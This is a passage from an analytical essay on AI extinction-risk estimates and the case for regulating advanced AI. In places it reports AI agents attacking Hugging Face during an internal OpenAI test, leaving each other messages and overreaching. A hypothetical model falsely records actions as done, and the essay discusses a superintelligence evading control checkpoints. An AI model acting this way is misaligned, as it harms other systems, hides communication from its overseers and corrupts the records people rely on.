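The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel has mostly published forecasts of events short of extinction. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. For an earlier report, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a rapid path. The average answer for 2030 was 23%, which the report at first wrongly presented as the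 probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the error, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*.

### Why the estimates differ

Some estimates of the risk differ because people are answering different questions. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50% if somebody builds superintelligence. Someone who agreed with him but thought there was only a 20% chance of it being built would put the overall risk of extinction from superintelligence at about 10%.

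Other differences come from who replies. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the 2023 survey's framing and its links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that its invitations didn't mention risk and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

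That is a good answer to the objection that worried people dominated the sample. But it also suggests that the 5% figure doesn't come from expertise in the subject, since people who had hardly thought about it gave the same answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

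People also handle small probabilities badly. In 2023 AI Impacts asked randomly chosen groups different versions of its question. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, but 10% when the question specified that humans had failed to control the AI. The second outcome is one form of the first, so it can't be more probable. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public put the chance of extinction by AI at a few per cent when they answered in percentages. When they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X", their median fell to less than one in a million.

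People can still disagree about AI risk after careful discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned spend weeks examining each other's arguments. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned. The two groups expected fairly similar things over the next few years, so little that happens before 2030 would narrow the gap.

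Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey disagreed widely, so neither the median nor the mean describes a consensus. While 26% gave a chance of at least 25%, nearly half gave less than 10%. Someone who considers every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, 18%, but a few very high answers can raise a mean a lot.

Repeating a number often does not make it more reliable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models typically gave that figure when asked the AI Impacts question. The models had probably learned it from text about human surveys and interviews, so their agreement adds almost no evidence. People who work in the same field and read the same articles also influence each other. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has said that his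 own impression of the risk is above 50%, but that he lowers it to between 10% and 20% because other experts disagree.

### Whether the numbers are false precision

The Breakthrough Journal essay objects to quoting "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. Its writers spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental collapse, and they distrust the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". Like Carlsmith's calculation, such numbers can't be checked against past cases.

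AI Impacts replies that policy already depends on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. A simple model shows what this reply can establish. Suppose a precaution would cost a share c of everything at stake and remove a share f of the risk. It is worth paying for if the probability of disaster, p, satisfies

p > c/f.

If a precaution costs 0.1% of what is at stake and removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth taking when the chance of disaster is above 1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance were below 1%, even if no official has named a figure.

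But the decision shows only whether the government's estimate is above or below the threshold. The government would make the same choice at 3% as at 30%, so the reply justifies rough ranges, not exact percentages. Someone whose estimate ranges from 0.1% to 20% can't get an answer from the formula and needs a rule for acting under uncertainty, such as Jonas's.

Step 5 can hold despite this much uncertainty. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the AI specialists' estimate of 3% is about 0.4% a decade, which implies more than twice as many deaths on average as the world's roads cause. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% a decade, which implies a third as many deaths as on the roads. Even that danger merits serious concern, though not the dread appropriate to a likely disaster. Anyone who rejects step 5 because the probability is too low must be confident that even the superforecasters'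 estimate is far too high.

The Breakthrough essay also argues that extinction is the wrong test. It criticises a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, even though such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. This is a good reason to fear outcomes short of extinction too, and many researchers already do. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread was a substantial or extreme cause for concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

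### What insiders' warnings are evidence for

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts, in which he also denied that the warning was a marketing stunt and said that senior staff expressed more fear in private than in the press.

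Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. For a healthy 40-year-old in a rich country, that would exceed the risk of dying from all other causes over the same period. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger was giving a personal view and considered the risk from present models low. He also said researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

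Hubinger's 10% is unrelated to the survey's 10% and much more pessimistic, because it covers only extinction and only ten years. Press summaries have sometimes made his claim even stronger. A summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which would shorten the period to less than four years, though the article itself has the right wording.

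These people know different things. Coxon can report reliably what his colleagues said and how the companies behaved, but he is no better placed than outsiders to know whether those colleagues were right. Hubinger's remark that no plan exists is more informative than his percentage, because alignment is his job and he would probably know of a plan. Hinton understands neural networks as well as anyone, but he left Google in 2023, so his support for Hubinger's estimate reflects general judgement more than inside knowledge. Tom Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes another prominent alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, who now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano gives no number there, and people might survive the loss of control he warns about.

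In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity could lose control of it. He is in a good position to know what Meta's next models can do. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian agreed with much of the statement but pointed out that it called for "meaningfully different actions" by the industry without promising that Meta would slow down or asking governments to step in. A promise that required Meta to give something up would have been better evidence that Wang believed the warning.

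The number of insiders who speak out is also hard to interpret, because employees who aren't worried have little reason to resign or post about it. Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the shutdown experiments, recorded interviews with 22 current and former staff of leading AI companies and has published 12 of them. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes Palisade's admission that the sample isn't representative. Palisade found people through its contacts, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. One of those interviewed, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

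### The charge that fear is good for business

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else. The story implies that a product that might destroy the world must be very powerful, and that its engineers must be exceptional. Ball thinks that journalists accept this too easily and assume that whoever builds the technology knows best.

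Ball thinks the companies have come to believe the story themselves, so he doesn't accuse them of simply lying. He objects to who counts as an expert, because skill at training models doesn't make someone good at predicting how governments, armies or markets will respond, and extinction would depend on all of them. That is a strong reason to hear from a wider range of people. His argument explains less well where the fear came from, because I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom wrote about it long before companies sold chatbots. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's book and Stephen Hawking's warnings.

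A speaker's motive doesn't affect whether a claim is true, but it does affect how much the claim should change anyone's mind. That depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger. A warning from an executive who would give it 80% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it weren't, should raise that estimate only to about 13%. The resignation of a researcher who would be four times as likely to quit in protest if the danger were real should raise it to about 31%. These figures are invented, and a second resignation prompted by the first should have less effect than they suggest. If the executive would be equally likely to give the warning either way, it should leave the estimate at 10%.

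People can also have a financial interest in playing down the dangers of AI, not just in exaggerating them. Warnings may impress investors, but they also invite regulation and frighten customers. New Humanist points out that Peter Thiel, an investor in several AI companies, has warned against overregulation driven by fear. If motive were enough to dismiss people who warn about AI, it would be enough to dismiss Thiel too.

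### Earlier panics and the costs of fear

Michael Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI. The comparison with Covid appears only in the headline, and it is poor evidence that fear of AI is baseless. Covid killed millions of people, so people had good reason to fear it even where governments overreacted. If AI is similar, people could respond with a badly drafted law and still have been right to be afraid.

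Other failed predictions are more relevant, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. Famines on that scale never came. Such cases are a good reason to be less confident in any forecast of disaster. But a list of failed warnings omits the ones that were correct, such as the chemists' warning in the 1970s that certain gases would damage the ozone layer. Jonas also noted that people issue such warnings to prevent the disaster, so if they succeed, the warning looks mistaken afterwards.

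Fear can do harm even when it is warranted. New Humanist warns that it can lead democracies to adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and that governments may make rushed decisions in secret. Yoshua Bengio told the magazine that public awareness is one of the most important factors in managing catastrophic risk from AI. Awareness is growing. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 American adults, taken within a week of Coxon's resignation. In it, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and another 46% saw a moderate or significant risk that it would.

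The survey evidence doesn't support near-certainty, so that 17% are more afraid than the evidence warrants, even if the danger is real. Constant dread would also do most people little good, because they can affect AI only by voting, campaigning or choosing where to work. Moderate fear is useful to people who can act on it, such as engineers who decide whether a test environment is secure, or managers who are warned that agents have been leaving each other messages.

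## Whether this regulation should take priority

Someone who fears advanced AI still has to decide what governments should give up to regulate it. Step 6 of the argument is that this regulation should take priority. It depends on premise 6a, that the regulation would do more good than legislators' other options, with acceptable downsides. Whether that is true depends partly on what the regulation would take priority over.

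### What "priority" could mean

Giving this regulation priority could mean putting it ahead of work on other harms from AI, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. The main drawback would then be that legislators, regulators and researchers had less attention for those harms. It could also mean priority over faster innovation, in which case a government would accept later medicines or slower growth in return for safety. Or it could mean priority over other global risks, so that money and diplomatic effort would move from pandemics, nuclear weapons or climate change to AI.

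A person can accept one of these and reject the others. A minister might hold back a powerful model for six months of testing without cutting the pandemic budget. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* calls only for AI to be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though people sometimes quote it as if it put AI above everything else.

### Severity, irreversibility and time

The case for priority starts with the size of the possible loss. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms work this way, admitting many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack in order to miss very few who are. NASA's managers did the opposite before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people. They claimed to aim for a catastrophic failure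 rate of 1 in 100,000, while their engineers thought the rate was about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

The aviation figure is a rate per flight, and nobody has defined the equivalent of a flight for AI. Price calls the figure a very crude upper bound, and his principle doesn't need an exact number. But the principle only identifies which dangers deserve a serious look, without ranking them, and Price wants the same community to work on AI's immediate and long-term risks together.

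The case for giving this regulation priority is stronger because the harm could be irreversible. People made cars and aircraft safer by learning from crashes, but nobody could learn from a disaster that left no survivors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence. This concern applies to a sudden and complete loss of control, but much less to clumsy early failures, which people could survive and study.

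Lawmaking is slow, which is a reason to start early. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If a law takes two years to pass and come into force, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, AI will be completing tasks 64 times as long when the law takes effect as when legislators began work.

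The same speed can make a detailed rule obsolete before it applies. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, warn that regulators may settle on categories too early. For example, a law that treats all AI in insurance as high-risk covers software that only reads the form as well as software that refuses a claim. The argument from time therefore supports early investment in expert staff, reporting systems and adjustable powers better than it supports detailed rules.

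### The expected-loss calculation

Supporters of priority often multiply the size of the loss by its probability. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 deaths,

roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War. A law that removed just one hundredth of this danger would save 800,000 lives on average, which very few laws do.

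However, the formula gives an alarming answer for almost any probability if the loss is large enough. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Someone who also counts ten thousand trillion future people gets 10,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-trillion chance. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who can talk a man out of his wallet, however little the man believes him, by promising a large enough reward.

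Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the surveys described earlier, but their answers are personal judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. They compare AI risk to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected gaps in their measurements, and further observations ruled out an impact. The true risk from a misaligned superintelligence might similarly turn out to be zero, so they want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty.

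Price answers that the engineers who warned about *Challenger* had no large trials to rely on either. Governments may likewise have to act on rough estimates, but that doesn't show that 1% is the right estimate.

A more serious problem for step 6 is that the calculation measures the danger and not what a law would do about it. The expected number of lives a law saves is

p × L × f,

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the number of deaths, and f is the share of the risk that the law removes. Nobody has measured f for any AI law, and it could be negative if, for instance, the law drove research to less careful developers. With p at 1%, a law with an f of 1% saves 800,000 lives on average, and a law with an f of −1% costs 800,000. If a legislator thinks these are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero, no matter how large L is.

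So the more severe the possible disaster, the greater both the harm of a bad law and the benefit of a good one. Supporters of step 6 need to show how a particular rule would block a particular route to disaster. OpenAI found that its commercial safeguards sharply reduced its agents' overreach. This is a small example of the kind of evidence they need, though it concerns only present models and rules a company set for itself.

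### The argument from distraction

Many critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews.

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
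2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for instance, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They note that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

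Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023. Some of the evidence is also out of date, since several American states now have laws aimed at catastrophic risk. The argument also depends on the unsupported assumption that the attention would do more good where it was before. If the danger of extinction is large enough, moving some attention to it would be sensible.

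The best direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

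The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The effect didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

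These experiments tested what members of the public think just after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding or the attention of regulators. Distraction is more plausible in a parliament than among the public, because a legislative committee with time for one bill has to choose between problems that a reader can worry about at the same time. Nobody has yet tested for distraction in parliaments nearly as well.

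Campaigners for regulation may not need to warn of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, and that hearing about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health raises people's concern more.

### Human frailty and checkpoints

Another objection is that ordinary precautions against human failings would deal with the danger. Swoboda and colleagues set it out roughly as follows.

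1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, greed or poor foresight.
2. So people can reduce the threat by reducing those failings.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them in any case.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues think the argument contains an important truth but doesn't establish its conclusion. Working out which failings matter most may require studying the extreme scenarios. The first premise also looks false if several research teams could each act responsibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can call the lack of coordination a human failing too, but then every accident with any technology counts as a human failing, and the premise is no guide to action. Swoboda and colleagues add that leading experts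 disagree so completely about AI that at least one side must be badly wrong, which gives little reason for confidence that people will overcome their limitations in time.

The practical half of the argument is still useful for choosing which regulations to adopt, though it doesn't justify delaying regulation. Staff at OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. Better procedures might have prevented the attack without any theory of superintelligence.

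The checkpoints argument is more optimistic.

1. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.
2. At each checkpoint, people could intervene.
3. So people can prevent the disaster by making the right decisions.

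In *Some of All Fears*, the sportswriter and technology commentator Andrew Sharp (2026) lists some real barriers of this kind. Launching a nuclear weapon takes several people, and large banks keep backups disconnected from any network. If people had an even chance of stopping the threat at each of five independent checkpoints, it would get past all five only about 3% of the time. But the checkpoints may not be independent, because commercial pressure that led people to ignore one would probably lead them to ignore the others.

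Swoboda and colleagues consider the checkpoints unreliable once a superintelligence exists, because it could copy itself, hack into weapons systems or persuade people to help it. They assume it would be enormously skilled at persuasion and hacking, which they treat as part of the definition of superintelligence. The checkpoints might well stop a system with more uneven abilities. They see more promise in the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, but that requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and cooperate to avoid building it. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined.

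Even if the checkpoints argument succeeds, it doesn't count against step 6. A checkpoint works only if somebody has the authority and information to use it, and regulation is one way to provide both.

### What regulation could cost

#### Lost benefits

An essay in the magazine Persuasion responds to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty banning superintelligence by arguing that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. An AI that could design a deadly virus could also help design vaccines against it, and AI might help people deal with asteroids, climate change or a collapse in food supplies. A ban would prevent these benefits as well as the danger.

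How much delay is worth accepting depends on how many deaths it would cause and how much it would lower the chance of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay caused by regulation would result in six million more deaths. With eight billion people at risk, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.9%. Someone who thinks the chance is only one in 100,000 should reject the delay, because even removing the danger completely would save 80,000 lives on average. The calculation assumes that medical progress has to wait for the most powerful models, although researchers could keep using existing ones.

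#### Rules that help large companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting it by frightening governments. Rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends this. A $2 million audit is a trivial expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million.

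LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was then releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The dispute continued in 2026. Willison reports that an open letter in July defended open models. Anthropic didn't sign it but said it had never advocated banning open models.

Narayanan and Kapoor add a safety argument. If licences leave only a few companies able to build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same model and share its faults. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

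Legislators can reduce the risk of capture by applying expensive duties only to the largest developers. They can also look at what companies ask for in return for accepting rules. A company seeking capture would want protection from stricter state laws and from lawsuits. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes both weakening companies' liability and broadly preventing states from passing their own laws. That is evidence that he isn't seeking capture, though Anthropic could still gain from rules that its smaller rivals struggled to meet.

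#### The race with China

Opponents of regulation often argue that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar problem between companies. The table gives invented values that a country might place on each outcome.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country slows down | 60 | 20 |
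| Country races | 100 | 40 |

Racing is better for the country whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 40, although both could have had 60.

The risk of disaster only partly changes this. Suppose that if either country races, there is a probability q of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing against a rival that has slowed down is then worth 100(1 − q), which is less than the 60 from slowing down too if q is above 40%. If winning alone is worth only 70, q only has to exceed about 14%. But if the rival races anyway, slowing down doesn't remove the danger, and racing is still better for a country than slowing down. Fear alone therefore doesn't end a race, and each side also needs reliable evidence that the other has slowed down.

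Public statements from the American and Chinese governments have not been encouraging. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and reports that Beijing dismissed a slowdown led by American companies as a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have nevertheless agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Micah Carroll of OpenAI fears that in an AI race "no nation will win, and we will all lose together" (Deseret News, 2026).

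Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will race to weaken safety rules for everyday uses of AI. Countries competed to build nuclear weapons but not to build careless nuclear power stations, because the damage from an accident falls mostly on the country that allows it. This is a good point about faulty medical software, but it wouldn't apply to an agent that escaped onto the internet, because the damage could spread to other countries.

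#### Emergency powers

Powers that governments take in an emergency tend to outlast it. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it repeatedly, and wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law when it ended two years later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar problem if governments try to stop the spread of powerful AI. As training becomes cheaper, more people will be able to do it, and governments will need increasingly harsh surveillance to stop them. They also hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

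Time limits and court review would reduce this danger. The second point is harder to answer, because people who reject premise 4 will see a ban on training as enforcing someone else's theory. But the point is much weaker against a duty to report accidents.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have governments build resilience, meaning society's ability to keep working after a shock, than restrict who can build powerful AI. They doubt that developers can make a model impossible to misuse, because a harmful task may consist of harmless parts. A model that writes a persuasive e-mail can't distinguish a marketing department from a thief. E-mail filters, secure browsers and trained staff are better defences. Likewise, companies that sell the materials for making a virus can check their customers, whether or not those customers used AI.

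This approach works well against misuse and accidents. It is also useful when experts disagree, because better computer security helps however AI develops. But defences take time to build and might not stop a system much more capable than the people who built them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that making strong models widely available would help defenders and limit the power of large companies, but could also release a superintelligence that nobody could recall. They recommend cautiously promoting open models for now and being ready to change course.

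Their preference depends heavily on rejecting premises 3 and 4. Someone who gives those premises even a modest probability could accept nearly all of their defences and still want some control over the most powerful models.

### The 2026 calls to pace development

People inside the AI companies began asking for such control in 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that AI research might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that the American government support an international effort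 to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

The Decoder points out that this is a request for the ability to slow AI development, not for an actual slowdown. People who disagree about almost everything else could sign such a modest request, so the number of signatures shows broad support for having the option but is little evidence of how many people support a slowdown.

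Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps.

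1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

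Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. In the formula above, he is claiming that f is large, and he supports this with informed judgement but no measurement.

Amodei's plan answers some of the objections better than others. Outside evaluators would provide the evidence rivals need before they slow down. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown doesn't cost the United States its lead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Beijing could easily take this as a reason not to cooperate, which would make the third step harder. The newspaper also reports that Anthropic is preparing to go public,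 and a coordinated slowdown would suit a company that is already ahead. Sharp objects that Amodei's earlier warnings have aged badly, starting with the belief in 2019 that OpenAI's GPT-2, very weak by today's standards, was too dangerous to release.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposals give safety priority over faster innovation, but they don't require governments to neglect other harms from AI or other global risks.

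Each group has tended to ask another group to act. The employees appealed to the American government. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws instead called on the companies to coordinate, which they described as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Measures that both sides accept

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest choosing policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the beliefs behind them were wrong. The table applies this test to five measures.

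| Measure | If superintelligence is coming | If AI remains an ordinary technology |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | Gives early warning of agents that escape control | Shows which products fail and why |
| Outside testing | May reveal dangerous abilities or aims | Finds faults that companies miss or hide |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Lets staff warn of a reckless project | Lets staff report negligence or fraud |
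| Promoting open-weight models | Makes a dangerous model impossible to recall | Increases competition and helps defenders |
| Licensing powerful models | Leaves fewer developers to supervise | Reduces competition and spreads shared faults |

The top three measures pass, and people who agree on little else support them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Persuasion essay scorns talk of extinction but calls for independent experts to monitor and test the more powerful systems. Amodei also wants outside testing and auditing.

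Aviation offers a good model for incident reporting. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, usually without penalty, so investigators learn about many near misses as well as crashes. AI companies could use a similar system to report near misses, such as the messages that OpenAI's agents left each other in May. Over several years, these reports would help researchers estimate which rules reduce risk and by how much.

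These measures are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the chance of disaster is far below 1%, so legislators can adopt them without first settling the argument about superintelligence. The writers who agree on these measures disagree about what should happen after a failed test. The Persuasion essay proposes that independent experts approve the more powerful systems, which implies that they could also refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose requiring licences to build powerful models. Mowshowitz, who wants much stronger controls, notes in his commentary on Amodei's second essay that the major companies already test their models and use outside testers, but nothing forces them to act on the results. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given their embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

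## What to regulate: uses, models, autonomy or superintelligence

A law that requires tests or licences has to define what needs them. Legislators can regulate uses of AI, the base models underneath, the autonomy people give agents, or capability itself, as a ban on superintelligence would.

An invented case helps to compare the four targets of regulation. A company trains a base model with 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and earns billions of dollars a year from it. Three other organisations build agents on the model. A software firm's agent reads hospital patients' records and orders tests, an investment firm's agent trades shares, and a laboratory's agent plans chemical syntheses and runs the robots. When a tool fails, the model sometimes carries on as though the tool had worked. As a result, the hospital agent records a blood test that never took place, the trading agent counts shares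 the firm still owns as sold, and the chemistry agent treats a substance as safe because the hazard check returned nothing.

| Target of the law | Who must comply | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The firms that sell and use each agent | Unsafe behaviour in the hospital and the market | Most of what the laboratory does, and the common cause |
| Base model | The model's developer | The fault at its source, if the developer looks for it | How customers set up their agents, and small specialised models |
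| Autonomy | Whoever builds the scaffold and sets the permissions | Agents that act before anyone can check them | Bad advice that a tired doctor approves |
| Superintelligence | The developer and its backers | A model far more capable than this one may be | All three accidents |

### Rules for uses

Most of the law that applies to these agents depends on their use. In the European Union, software meant to diagnose or treat patients is usually a medical device. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes it as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. The maker must then manage its risks, keep logs and design it so that a person can oversee it. The hospital must assign someone with suitable training to oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from August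 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading, which older financial rules cover. European firms that trade by algorithm must test their software, limit its orders and be able to cancel them all at once. In the United States, after the flash crash of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission required brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits. Knight Capital broke this rule in August 2012, when faulty software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. The firm lost over $460 million, and the commission later fined it $12 million. The rule would apply to an AI agent in the same way, because it limits orders regardless of the technology that sends them.

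Under rules based on use, the chemistry agent faces the least scrutiny, although it is the agent that could do the most harm in the wrong hands. The AI Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Laws on chemical weapons, controlled drugs and workplace safety still bind the laboratory, but nobody has to check the agent before it starts work.

They also leave each regulator with only some of the evidence. A medical authority would hear about the blood test and a financial one about the shares, and neither would have much reason to suspect a common cause. A more serious gap is the period before a model has any customers. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model during a test inside OpenAI, so there was no medical, financial or other use for a regulator to classify.

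### Why rules written for one task fit general models badly

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these difficulties to the last decade of policy, when legislators developed methods for programs that do one job, such as scoring loan applicants, and then applied them to general-purpose models. The paper identifies four differences between the two kinds of AI that cause problems for this approach.

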